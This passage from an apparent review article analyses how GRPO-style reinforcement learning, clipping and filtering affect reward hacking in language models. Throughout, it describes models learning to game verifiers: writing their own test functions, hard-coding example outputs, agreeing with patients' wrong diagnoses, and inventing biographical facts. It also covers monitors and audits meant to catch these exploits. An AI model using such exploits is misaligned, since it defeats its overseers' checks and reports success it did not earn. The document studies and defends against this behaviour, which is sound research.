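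On mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Aperture raised the share of mixed groups from 46% to 61% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. Dynamic sampling alone reached 38.5%, and the two together reached 40.1%. Adding Aperture also reduced the amount of generation dynamic sampling needed from 1.48 to 1.23 times that of the unfiltered run.

The preparation used 14.7% as many answers as the main run. Aperture matched the unfiltered run's best accuracy after 68.5% of training, so it needed about 15% fewer generated answers in total. On a set of problems the model could already mostly solve, Aperture gave no benefit (73.9% compared with 74.2%).

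Ellison and colleagues tested whether Aperture adds something beyond current difficulty. They grouped prompts by measured starting success rate, then trained separately on the halves of each group with high and low Aperture scores. Among the hardest third of the mathematics prompts, training on the high-scoring half gave 40.1% accuracy, compared with 32.8% for the low-scoring half.

Forecasting may not explain all of this large gap. Four answers give a very rough estimate of a success rate. A prompt that the model solves 20% of the time has a 41% chance of producing four wrong answers, which is also what an impossible prompt produces. The copy's four answers help distinguish such prompts even if training has changed nothing. Sampling eight answers from the original model would show how much of the benefit comes from better measurement.

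### Learning from unanimous groups

Le and colleagues argue that systems should use unanimous groups instead of discarding them. If all eight answers to a prompt are right, the model can still become more likely to repeat them, and if all eight are wrong, less likely. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups unchanged and replaces the zero advantages in unanimous groups:

- all answers right: advantage = α × H
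- all answers wrong: advantage = −α × (H_max − H)

H is the entropy of the next-token distribution at that position, H_max is the highest entropy anywhere in the answer, and α is a constant, usually 0.1. In a group whose answers are all right, a token chosen at a position with entropy 1.5 gets an advantage of +0.15, while one at a position with entropy 0.02 gets +0.002. In a group whose answers are all wrong, if H_max is 2, the same two tokens get −0.05 and −0.198. This is meant to reinforce the high-entropy choices that shape an argument and to avoid penalizing them heavily when the argument fails.

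RL-ZVP's average accuracy was 2.8 points higher than GRPO's for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter one. It also beat dynamic sampling by 1.0 and 5.5 points when both made the same number of updates, although dynamic sampling had generated several times as many answers. GRPO's accuracy on the larger model dropped sharply in the first 200 updates before recovering, while RL-ZVP's rose steadily.

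The gains on the larger model are too big to dismiss as noise in the test answers. On MATH-500, for example, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 89.7%. Why the method works is less clear.

In an ablation on the smaller model, average accuracy over three benchmarks was 46.8% for GRPO and 49.9% for RL-ZVP. When the advantages in unanimous groups were set to +1 and −1, accuracy was 46.9%. Le and colleagues conclude that the entropy weights are essential. But this change also made most of the advantages much larger, and the method is sensitive to their size. RL-ZVP's accuracy was 46.8% at α = 0.05, the same as GRPO's, and 45.8% at α = 0.3. A constant advantage of around ±0.05 would have been a fairer comparison.

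Much of the difference in this ablation also comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 questions. The 6.6-point gain on that test has a standard error of up to 3.9 points from chance variation in the answers.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that all unanimous groups carry useful information. A baseline that depends only on the preceding text does not change the average gradient, and the entropy H at a position also depends only on that text. For a prompt that the model always solves, the extra advantages therefore contribute nothing to the average gradient at the first update, apart from the effect of dividing by answer length. They add noise to the update without providing information about which answers are better.

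When the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers are all correct by chance. Choices that lead to correct solutions are more common in these groups, so RL-ZVP can use them to train the model to prefer those choices. GRPO can teach the same preference using groups for the same prompt that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

For prompts that the model always fails, the H part of the advantage again averages out, but the H_max part does not. The H_max part penalises an answer more if the model was very uncertain at any point in it. On average, the update therefore favours wrong answers in which the model was never very uncertain, which is close to rewarding confidence. The update also favours longer wrong answers, because dividing by answer length makes the penalty on each token smaller.

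This may help explain why entropy fell and answers grew longer during training. Le and colleagues read both trends as signs of more confident and thorough reasoning, and they may be right, since accuracy also rose. But the same pressure towards confidence and longer answers would exist even on problems where the model was making no progress.

RL-ZVP also depends more on the verifier being right than GRPO does. When every answer in a group earns the reward, GRPO stops reinforcing them, but RL-ZVP continues, even if every answer earned it by exploiting a flaw in the verifier.

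### Does a shortage of gradients cause stagnation?

The case for filtering depends on the assumption that training stalls because too few groups produce a gradient. Two 2026 studies allow a more direct check of this explanation.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined hard prompts that an earlier study had labelled unlearnable. The model occasionally solved these prompts but seemed not to improve on them. Chakma's team trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 1,023 mathematics problems in five separate runs, using groups of eight.

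| Prompts | Rise in reward per 100 updates | Updates with a gradient, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.380 | 5.26 |
| Learnable | 0.112 | 3.13 |
| Labelled unlearnable | 0.042 | 2.14 |

The supposedly unlearnable prompts did improve, but slowly. They produced fewer mixed groups, which is consistent with the starvation explanation. But the shortage is too small to account for the slow progress, because these prompts received 68% as many useful updates as the learnable ones and improved at 38% of the rate.

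Each of the 156 hard prompts in this part of the analysis received a gradient in at least one of the five runs. About 22% of them improved slowly even though they received at least as many useful updates as the average learnable prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation did not slow the hard prompts' improvement either, since it gave them a scaling factor 17% larger than the easy prompts had.

Dynamic sampling could give such prompts more updates, especially if it resamples the same prompt until the group has mixed rewards, but it would not make each update more effective. Chakma and colleagues suggest that the model may learn little from the rewarded answers, for instance because a correct final answer can follow from poor reasoning. They could not check this because they had not saved the training answers.

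The study also suggests caution about filters that rely on estimated difficulty. The team labelled a prompt as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts, then examined how well two independent sets of labels would agree. With eight answers per prompt, only 63% of the prompts labelled hard in at least one set would be labelled hard in both. Reaching 80% agreement takes about 40 answers per prompt, and reaching 90% takes a projected 242.

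Dynamic sampling avoids this problem because it filters each group after its rewards are known. Rules that permanently remove a prompt are riskier because the model may still be able to solve it. Of 218 hard prompts that had earned no reward in at least one training run, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

Unreliable labels may still do little damage to the final model. Chakma and colleagues compared a removal rule that discarded 5% of the usable training signal with one that discarded 28%. Accuracy on new problems differed by less than one point, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size.

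Aphale and Liu's study of overtrained starting models appears to support starvation more strongly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to imitate worked solutions for 1.0 to 5.8 passes over the data, then applied reinforcement learning. More imitation raised the model's starting success rate from 15% to 19%, but lowered the best pass@10 (the share of problems solved within ten attempts) reached during reinforcement learning from 81% to 48%.

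Aphale and Liu blame a cycle in which low entropy leads to identical answers, which produce no gradient, so the model cannot recover. The 2% success rate mentioned earlier comes from step 200 of the most heavily trained model. It implies that about 85% of groups have identical rewards.

But the success rate fell too early for this explanation. By step 50, it had already dropped from 19% to 8.5%, more than half of the total decline. At that rate, the formula still predicts that just over half of the groups are mixed, so the shortage of gradients was at least partly a result of the decline. A group with no gradient also cannot push the model towards worse answers. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum and weight decay in the optimiser caused the decline, but they did not test this.

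In the run the paper describes in detail, pass@10 also rose without any intervention, from its low of 18% at step 200 to 33% at step 400. The true share of unanimous groups in training may have been lower than 85%, because a similar model had solved each training problem in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts.

Another of their runs is even harder to explain by starvation. Aphale and Liu retrained the worst starting model with label smoothing, which spreads some probability over every token and so raises entropy. The retrained model started with a success rate of 60%, at which the formula predicts that only about 2% of groups are unanimous. It had high entropy and plenty of mixed groups at the start, but it still collapsed. In this single run, pass@10 never exceeded 21% at any check during reinforcement learning, the lowest result in the study.

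Refilling batches might have helped the overtrained model recover after step 200, but it would have required nearly seven times as many answers per update. It could have helped much less with the earlier decline, when about half or more of the groups still had mixed rewards. All of these runs used Clip-Higher with an upper limit of 1.28, and it did not prevent that decline.

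## What the mathematics says about clipping, filtering and reward hacking

Neither clipping nor filtering uses information about whether a rewarded answer is correct. Their effect on reward hacking therefore depends on how training treats two answers that earn the same reward when only one is correct.

### When exploits gain on correct answers

Moya and colleagues analyse training against a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some exploits. They leave out clipping and filtering, and replace noisy training steps with smooth movement along the exact gradient of the average reward.

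Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and let q, the hacked share, be the fraction of accepted answers that are exploits. For each kind of answer (correct, exploit or rejected), let s be the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in parameter space that makes it more likely. The log-odds of exploits against correct answers, log(q/(1 − q)), then change at the rate

rate = p(1 − p) × (leakage + hack bias)

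leakage = (s_exploit − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected)

hack bias = q × |s_exploit − s_correct|²

Hack bias is never negative. Exploits make up a share q of the answers that training reinforces, so training pushes harder towards them as q grows.

Leakage can be positive or negative. Suppose most of a coding model's rejected programs crash, and shorter programs crash less often. If exploits are even shorter than correct programs, learning to write short programs helps exploits most, and leakage is positive. Leakage is negative if correct programs instead avoid crashes by handling unusual inputs carefully, which exploits do not do.

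In the simplest case, the model chooses among one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, each with its own logit. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so exploits become more common relative to correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. If a model gives 40% correct answers and 5% exploits, the hacked share of its accepted answers falls. Exploits still become more common at first, because both kinds of accepted answer take probability from the rejected one, but the log-probability of the correct answer rises 3.6 times as fast as that of the exploit.

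Moya and colleagues also trained a small model with shared parameters, in which they could calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start, and reward rose in every case.

| Starting hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rises |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | rises, then falls |
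| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | falls |
| 0.3 | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | rises briefly, then falls |
| 0.3 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rises |

The three cases with a starting hacked share of 0.3 differ only in the features of the rejected answers. Whether exploits take over can therefore depend on those features as well as on how common the exploits are.

A growing hacked share does not always mean that the model is getting worse. Training also turns rejected answers into correct ones, and correctness falls only when

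p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

Both conditions apply to a single moment in training. The gradients and the hacked share keep changing, so the formula cannot be used to predict a whole run from its starting point.

### What rewards alone cannot guarantee

Moya and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the policy and the verifier's rewards can guarantee fewer exploits without also losing correct answers.

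The proof compares two tasks that have the same prompts, tests and starting model but differ in which answers are correct. For example, two programs, A and B, might both pass the tests for a programming problem, with A correct and B an exploit in the first task, and the reverse in the second. If training uses the same random numbers for both tasks, the model samples the same answers, the verifier gives the same rewards and the optimiser makes the same update at every step, so the two runs are identical. A rule that makes B less likely therefore makes an exploit less likely in the first task and a correct answer less likely in the second.

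The theorem is about smooth training, but the argument that the two runs stay identical proceeds step by step, so it also covers clipping and filtering. The clipping mask depends on ratios and advantages, and the filter depends on rewards, all of which are the same in both runs. The argument also holds for a different ε, a different ratio test or a filter that predicts which groups will be mixed, as long as the new rule uses only the same information.

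The same reasoning rules out reliable detection. A monitor that uses only the training record will raise an alarm equally often whether or not exploits exist. Even if we know that some accepted answers are exploits, the monitor cannot identify with certainty which ones.

This limits what can be guaranteed, but a rule can still succeed on a particular task. If the exploits in one environment start with rarer tokens than the correct solutions, a limit on rare tokens will slow the exploits more. Knowledge of the task can also exclude the reversed version, since anyone who finds a list of memorised test outputs in program B knows that it is not the intended solution. The theorem also does not determine how fast exploits spread, so a rule might delay them by slowing all learning.

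A reference penalty cannot escape the limit either, but it does restrict how far the policy can move from its starting point. Under exact gradient training from the reference model, with rewards of 0 and 1, Moya and colleagues show that

KL divergence of whole answers ≤ (1 − starting acceptance rate) / β

change in the probability of an exploit ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

where β is the penalty's coefficient. If the verifier accepts 45% of answers at the start, these bounds keep the exploit rate within 10 percentage points of its starting value only if β is at least 27.5. That is so strong that the model would probably learn very little. A weaker penalty may still help, but this bound does not show that it will.

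### How long clipping can delay an exploit

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that clipping does not change the average direction of training to first order when the steps are small compared with the clipping range, because the ratios stay so close to 1 that they rarely reach a limit. This result applies poorly to a run with 16 updates per batch, in which some tokens do reach the limits. Park and colleagues found that when this happens, clipping affects entropy to the same order in the step size as the reward does.

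Clipping can delay an exploit when tokens reach the upper limit. Suppose the exploit depends on one unlikely token, such as the first token of a line that defines a fake test function, and that the token's probability must grow 500-fold, from 0.001 to 0.5. If the limit held exactly and the probability rose by the maximum factor at every rollout step, this would take 35 steps with a limit of 1.2 and 26 with Clip-Higher's limit of 1.28.

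The delay is shorter if the exploit depends on several moderately unlikely tokens, because each token's probability can grow by the full factor at every step. The table gives the minimum number of rollout steps for the whole exploit's probability to rise from 0.001 to 0.5.

| What makes the exploit unlikely | Limit 1.2 | Limit 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.001 | 35 | 26 |
| Two tokens at about 0.032 each | 18 | 13 |
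| Three tokens at 0.1 each | 12 | 9 |

These figures are not forecasts. The upper limit is not strict, so an exploit could spread sooner. It could also take much longer, because training may raise the token's probability by far less than 20% per step even with no limit.

Clipping delays rare tokens in correct answers as much as equally rare tokens in exploits. Suppose a correct method starts at a probability of 0.05 and an exploit at 0.001, each depends on one token, and both grow by the maximum factor at every step. With a limit of 1.2, the correct method passes 0.5 after 13 steps, when the exploit is at 0.011. With a limit of 1.28, it takes 10 steps, and the exploit is at 0.012. The looser limit speeds up both but barely changes the exploit's probability when the correct method passes 0.5. If the exploit starts out more common than the correct method, it reaches 0.5 first.

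The lower limit can slow the removal of an exploit. Suppose engineers repair the verifier when the exploit's key token has a probability of 0.5. If its probability could fall by at most 20% per rollout step, returning to 0.001 would take at least 28 steps.

Training runs often last hundreds of rollout steps, so the nine-step difference between the two upper limits is small. A nine-step delay helps mainly if someone inspects the answers during that time and can stop the run or fix the verifier.

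### How many exploits reach each update

Filtering changes how many groups with exploits contribute to an update. In the earlier training set, half of the prompts have a success rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.01. Suppose every success on the second half is an exploit, and the model generates 16 answers to each of 512 prompts.

In about 38 of the 256 groups from the second half, the only successes are then exploits. Nearly all 256 groups from the first half are mixed. The table compares training without a filter to two kinds of dynamic sampling, one that moves on to new prompts and one that resamples the same prompt.

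| Per update | No filter | New prompts | Same prompt resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups generated | 512 | 892 | 1,979 |
| Mixed groups with correct answers | 256 | 446 | 256 |
| Mixed groups with only exploits as successes | 38 | 66 | 256 |
| Exploit groups as a share of mixed groups | 13% | 13% | 50% |
| Exploit groups per 100 groups generated | 7.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |

If new prompts replace the filtered groups, as in *DAPO*, each update contains 74% more exploit groups and 74% more groups with correct answers, so the ratio between them does not change. The number of exploit groups per prompt sampled also stays the same. Filtering could therefore make hacking appear after fewer updates, but not after fewer generated answers.

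Resampling the same prompt is riskier in this example because it generates more answers to the prompts on which only an exploit can succeed. Practical systems limit how often they resample, which would reduce the effect.

Replacing filtered groups with new prompts has a larger effect as the model gets better at the honest problems. Once it solves them 99% of the time, only about 38 of their groups are mixed, and exploit groups make up half of all mixed groups with or without the filter. Filling the batch with mixed groups then raises the number of exploit groups per update from 38 to 256 and requires about 3,450 prompts.

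Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as AdamW, weaken these effects. Averaging over 512 mixed groups instead of 294 makes each update less noisy, but the 74% increase does not make the steps 74% longer. If noise dominates the gradient, the signal in each step grows by about 32%, both towards correct answers and towards exploits. Each update also requires 74% more generated answers, so at an unchanged learning rate the model moves about a quarter less per answer in both directions.

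Many systems also cap the length of the whole gradient, which has a similar effect. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that adaptive optimisers and such caps make the parameter step a nonlinear function of the gradient, so a result about the average gradient may not hold exactly for the average step.

### When nothing pushes back

As an exploit spreads, more groups consist entirely of answers that use it. When all sixteen answers in a group exploit the verifier, they receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero. Clipping then has no gradient to remove, and dynamic sampling discards the group.

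An occasional honest attempt does not reverse this. If one of the sixteen answers is an honest, correct solution, it gets the same reward as the fifteen exploits, so the group still produces no gradient. If the honest attempt fails, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and each exploit gets +0.26, which pushes the model further towards the exploit.

The mix of exploits and correct answers can also freeze before exploits take over completely. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, consider two accepted answers to one prompt, with probabilities P₁ and P₂ and separate parameters for each prompt. Under exact gradient training,

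rate of change of log(P₁/P₂) ∝ (P₁ − P₂) × (1 − pass rate)

The more common answer gains probability, but more and more slowly as the pass rate approaches 1. If a policy's answers are always accepted, and 70% are exploits and 30% are correct, it earns full reward and the reward gives no signal to change it.

Early luck can therefore have lasting effects. Rad and colleagues show that sampling a finite group adds random variation to training, in proportion to the learning rate and to 1/√G. Larger groups reduce this variation, but if chance tilts the mix towards exploits, the reward does not later correct it. They also show that verifier errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends, assuming the verifier accepts every kind of wrong answer at the same rate and is right more often than chance. Exploits can violate the first assumption, because a model can learn to repeat a particular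 wrong answer that the verifier accepts every time.

An exploit that works on only some prompts meets more resistance. On a prompt where the verifier rejects it, the exploit scores below the correct answers, and training makes it less likely. Because prompts share parameters, this can also make it less likely elsewhere. *Wrong the Same Way* derives an approximate condition for this effect. If the exploit is equally likely on every prompt and its gradients are similar across prompts, it tends to gain when

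share of prompts that accept the exploit > pass rate

An exploit that works on half of the prompts could spread while the model's pass rate is 30%, then decline once the pass rate reaches 70%. A universal exploit, which works on every prompt, does not decline in this way, because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

Filtering does not remove this resistance, because a rejected exploit gets a negative advantage only if another answer in its group succeeds, and dynamic sampling keeps those groups.

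*Wrong the Same Way* tests the idea with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that learns 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier accepts the right product and one wrong answer per problem. At the start, about 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were exploits. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, this share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, the share averaged 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and five ended below the starting share. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average. So a universal exploit can take over, but the absence of resistance does not guarantee that it will.

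When each problem had its own copy of the network, spreading one wrong answer over more problems made almost no difference, which is strong evidence that shared parameters cause the effect. The experiments used neither clipping nor filtering, and researchers had taught the model the exploits beforehand. A strong reference penalty also did harm when each exploit worked on only one problem. It kept the hacked share at its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the model to its starting mix of answers, which training would otherwise have improved.

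Repairing the verifier after an exploit has taken over may not be enough. If the exploit now earns 0, a group of sixteen exploits changes from all right to all wrong, and its advantages are still zero. If one answer in a thousand is correct, only 1.6% of groups contain a correct answer that training can reinforce. Dynamic sampling could help by collecting these groups, but it would have to generate about 63 groups to find each one.

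### What correctness labels change

Escaping the limit proved by Moya and colleagues takes information that the verifier does not supply. They propose audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct, and use the results to add a correction to each update:

correction = −λ × (gradient of the exploit probability, minus its component along the reward gradient)

With that component removed, the correction does not change the acceptance rate to first order, so any probability it takes from exploits goes to correct answers. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's push towards exploits, exploits become less likely and correct answers more likely.

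The proof assumes that audits cover every exploit the model produces, but partial audits can still give the right direction on average. If auditors check a random quarter of accepted answers, each exploit they find gets four times the weight. This weighting makes the correction noisier, and it doesn't work for exploits that the audits can never reach.

A simpler use of audits is to change the reward of each exploit they catch. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* shows that the value of the new reward matters. Suppose a group has four exploits and twelve failed answers, with 3.5 points for passing and 0.5 for failing.

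| Reward for caught exploits | Advantage of an exploit | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Giving a caught exploit the same reward as an ordinary failure leaves every response in the group with the same reward, so training stops reinforcing the exploit but does not discourage it. A reward of −2.5 is as far below the failure reward of 0.5 as the exploit's original reward of 3.5 is above it, so it exactly reverses the original update.

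The paper also calculates that audits are most useful while exploits are still rare. Its measure is the total advantage on exploits divided by the group size. If the successes in a group of sixteen are all exploits, auditing them with the reversed reward lowers this measure by 0.47 per label when there is one success, 0.12 when there are eight and 0.03 when there are fifteen. When all sixteen are exploits, the audit has no effect because the rewards are still equal afterwards.

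A group in which every answer passes the verifier can still be worth auditing if some answers are correct and others are exploits. The audit lowers the exploits' rewards, so the rewards in the group are no longer all equal. Filtering on the verifier's rewards before the audit would discard such groups, so the audit should come first.

These calculations hold for one frozen policy, but they predicted real runs fairly well. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of the total advantage on exploits at the start correctly predicted whether hacking would die out or persist. The size of the total was less informative, since one auditing rule lowered it more than the paper's main method did but left more hacking.

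Labels can also come from a trained classifier. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one to recognise exploits, using genuine answers that they had checked against task-specific measures, and reduce the reward for answers it flags. On a coding task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary PPO gamed the tests in 56.9% of answers and solved 37.1% of held-out problems. A reference penalty reduced gaming to 43.7% but lowered the share of problems solved to 34.8%. With the classifier, gaming fell to 18.4% and the model solved 38.4%. The checked answers supplied information about correctness that the reward lacked, so this result is consistent with the theorem. The classifier can still miss exploits unlike those in its training data.

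Engineers can instead use what they learn about exploits to repair the verifier. *Wrong the Same Way* compares two repairs that remove the same number of accepted errors. Removing a universal exploit led to 98.7% accuracy after training, while removing exploits that each worked on only one problem led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's average reward ended at 0.973 or higher after either repair, so engineers could not have used it to tell which repair worked better.

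## Training runs with flawed or exploitable rewards

The clearest way to test whether clipping and filtering affect reward hacking would be to train a model on a task with a known loophole, with and without Clip-Higher or dynamic sampling, and record when exploits take over. Five studies trained models on flawed rewards but did not make this comparison. They changed other settings, which affect how often exploits appear and how strongly training reinforces them.

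Deng and colleagues carried out the 325 coding runs described earlier. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) varied problem difficulty in a nearly identical coding task. The other three studies used a digit-replacement task, single-digit multiplication, and mathematics problems with guessable answers. In at least three of the five studies, clipping could not have had any effect.

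| Study | Task | Updates per batch | Could clipping act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Coding | not stated | unknown |
| Wong and colleagues | Coding, medical advice, biographies | one | no |
| Moya and colleagues | Replacing digits | at most one | no |
| Li and colleagues (*Wrong the Same Way*) | Multiplication | one, with no ratio or clipping | no |
| Wang and colleagues (*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*) | Mathematics, search agents | not stated | unknown |

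The coding runs by Deng and colleagues may belong with the "no" rows, because they use the same default learning rate, batch size, reference penalty and optimiser settings as the runs by Wong and colleagues, which were fully on-policy.

### More answers per prompt, earlier hacking

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the sampled answers are exploits. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, mostly on the task in which a model can write its own run_tests() function. Twenty runs used a second loophole, in which the flawed check ran only the few example tests shown in the prompt, so a program could pass by hard-coding their outputs. The prompt also asked for minimalist code.

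A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Runs from the same starting model also differed widely, depending on the order of the problems, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate.

Raising the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 could bring onset forward. Deng and colleagues explain that a rare exploit is more likely to turn up in a larger group, where training can then reinforce it. The GRPO formula supports this. If an exploit has a small probability p and every other answer fails, then

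average group coefficient ≈ p × √(G − 1)

For p = 0.001, the average push towards the exploit in each update is 0.0039 with groups of 16 and about twice that, 0.0079, with groups of 64.

But the number of prompts stayed at 16, so the larger groups also used four times as many answers per update. The push towards the exploit is half as strong per generated answer. Deng and colleagues measure onset in training steps, so their result does not show that larger groups lead to hacking after fewer generated answers. That would require hacking to begin in less than a quarter as many steps with groups of 64.

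Learning rate seems to have a large effect on reward hacking. In one recipe, Deng and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵. When they compared random halves of its ten runs, the two halves always had the same median and 20th percentile for hacking onset. Few or none of the runs probably reached onset, since any run that doesn't is assigned the final step. A rule that slows learning could therefore delay hacking without distinguishing exploits from correct answers.

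### Easy problems first

Engineers often start training on easy problems and move on to harder ones. In the coding runs, this order led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems are concentrated late in training, when the model has already found exploits and few correct answers compete with them.

This result may be partly due to how onset is measured. The share of exploits is calculated separately for each batch of 16 problems. Most batches contain a mixture of difficulties when the problems are in random order, but sorting them by difficulty produces some batches with only hard problems. Exploits can pass the 50% mark in one of those batches while they are still a minority across the whole training set. Measuring the share on a fixed set of test problems at regular intervals would remove this effect.

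The order of the problems can still affect when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand and used a simulator to choose four that should delay hacking. In real training runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. Accuracy just before onset, counting only correct solutions without exploits, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. This gain is small given that the runs trained almost twice as long before hacking began, but it shows that the delay did not impair learning of the task.

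For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other answer. It samples a group of answers, computes their GRPO advantages, and uses patterns from earlier runs to estimate how each result changes the probabilities on every problem. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average.

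The simulator succeeds without modelling clipping, which suggests that group-based advantages and the spread of behaviour between problems explain much of the difference between these recipes. But the recipes all used the same clipping range, so the simulator had no data on the effect of changing it.

### Harder problems, more hacking

Wong and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three sets of 992 coding problems. Before training, it solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. They ran each experiment ten times and counted a run as hacked if exploits came to outnumber correct answers, or if the model's answers degenerated.

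Without a monitor to catch exploits, reward hacking occurred in all ten runs on the hard set and six of ten on the easy set. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The timing is stronger evidence that the sets differ. Hacking began on average about 70 steps later on the easy set (p < 0.001), although this average seems to include runs with a monitor.

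The advantage formula suggests why easy problems help. An exploit earns the same reward as a correct answer, so each correct answer in the group lowers the exploit's advantage. Suppose a group of sixteen contains one exploit:

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | +3.87 |
| 3 | +1.73 |
| 8 | +0.88 |
| 15 | 0 |

The model's starting accuracy implies an average of about three correct answers per problem in the hard set and eight in the easy set. The number varies widely between problems, since many in the hard set probably had no correct answers. An exploit on one of those problems gets the full advantage of 3.87.

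Training on the easy set may have done more than delay hacking. Wong and colleagues extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change in hacking or accuracy. One explanation is that correct answers became common enough to remove most of the advantage of hacking. Another is that training had nearly stopped because the learning rate fell during each run. The extra steps may then have been too small to matter, depending on how the team restarted the schedule.

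This result is consistent with the one from Deng and colleagues, since in both studies hacking took hold sooner when the model faced many problems that it could rarely solve honestly. One study found more hacking when easy problems came first, an order that still includes the hard problems and groups them together. The other found less hacking when the problems were easier throughout, in a set that left out the hardest ones.

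### Would dynamic sampling have the same effect?

Neither team reports a test of dynamic sampling, so its effect here can only be inferred. Wong and colleagues built their hard set much as dynamic sampling would, by removing problems that the model had apparently solved in all sixteen attempts. The easier sets were not filtered this way. Dynamic sampling repeats this selection at every step, so training should become more like training on the hard set as the model improves.

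Problems that the model has mastered slow reward hacking only indirectly, by taking up places in the batch that would otherwise go to harder problems. A group of fifteen correct answers and one successful exploit has no gradient, because all sixteen receive the same reward. Replacing such groups to refill the batch gives those places to harder problems, so exploits should become dominant after fewer updates.

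As in the earlier calculation, that does not necessarily reduce the number of generated answers, because the model has to answer the mastered problems before the filter can discard them. The hard set required no extra answers, since Wong and colleagues generated 256 answers per step on every set.

Training with a system that predicts and skips mastered problems, or removes them permanently, is closer to training on the hard set, because it avoids that overhead. The effect on hacking also depends on what else the system removes. DEPO, the filter that predicts success rates with a small language model, also skips problems with a predicted success rate below 20%. A lone exploit gets the largest advantage on those problems, so DEPO might delay hacking even though it removes mastered problems.

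The easy set contained more problems that the model had mastered than the hard set did, and fewer that it almost never solved. Either difference could have delayed hacking, so comparing the two sets cannot separate these effects. Training on the hard set with and without its most difficult problems would help separate them.

### Exploits that earn only partial credit

In the coding task, exploits and correct answers earn equal rewards. Wong and colleagues also built a medical task in which an exploit earns less than a correct answer. Patients ask a question and suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. A reply earns 1 point if it agrees with a real doctor's answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient.

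Training without a monitor still made the model agree with more wrong diagnoses, even though a correct answer would have earned twice as much. GRPO's normalisation may contribute to this. If one reply in a group of sixteen agrees with the patient and earns 0.5 while the other fifteen earn nothing, its advantage is 3.87. A lone correct reply would earn 1 but get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in reward.

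In groups with some correct replies, replies that agree with the patient still get a positive advantage whenever the group's average reward is below 0.5. The model therefore learns to agree with the patient on questions it usually gets wrong.

The effect of filtering here depends on how the filter defines a unanimous group. A filter that compares rewards would keep a group with one agreeable reply that earned partial credit and fifteen failures, and dynamic sampling would search for more groups like it. The filter in *DAPO* counts correct answers instead, so it would discard this group, and training would not reinforce the agreeable reply. This works only if the system can distinguish full credit from partial credit, which it cannot do when an exploit earns the full reward.

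In a third task, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for detail, accuracy and quality, with double weight on detail. It learned to invent facts, and its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while the share of supported claims fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Rewards in this task take many values, so two answers rarely tie. Reward hacking spread even though a filter for groups with identical rewards would have removed almost nothing.

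Wong and colleagues also gave partial credit for honest work in the coding task by replacing the all-or-nothing reward with one proportional to the number of tests passed. This raised the average reward in a group, so the first 50 exploits in each run received smaller advantages. The time between the first exploit and widespread hacking grew, as the formula predicts, but the overall delay was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the number of answers that were exploits was about the same under both rewards.

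### Removing exploits from the batch

Clipping and zero-variance filtering both exclude part of the batch from the gradient. Excluding data does not always prevent reward hacking, even with perfect information about which answers to exclude. In another experiment, Wong and colleagues used the true labels to find every answer that cheated on the tests without solving the problem, and dropped those answers from training. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

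The labels covered only successful exploits, so two other kinds of answers stayed in the batch. Some solved the problem correctly and also replaced the test function, and training continued to reward them. Others tried to replace it and failed. In a run that the team examined closely, the two kinds together grew to make up most of the batch. The model learned from these answers to write its own tests habitually, even though they were not exploits by the strict definition.

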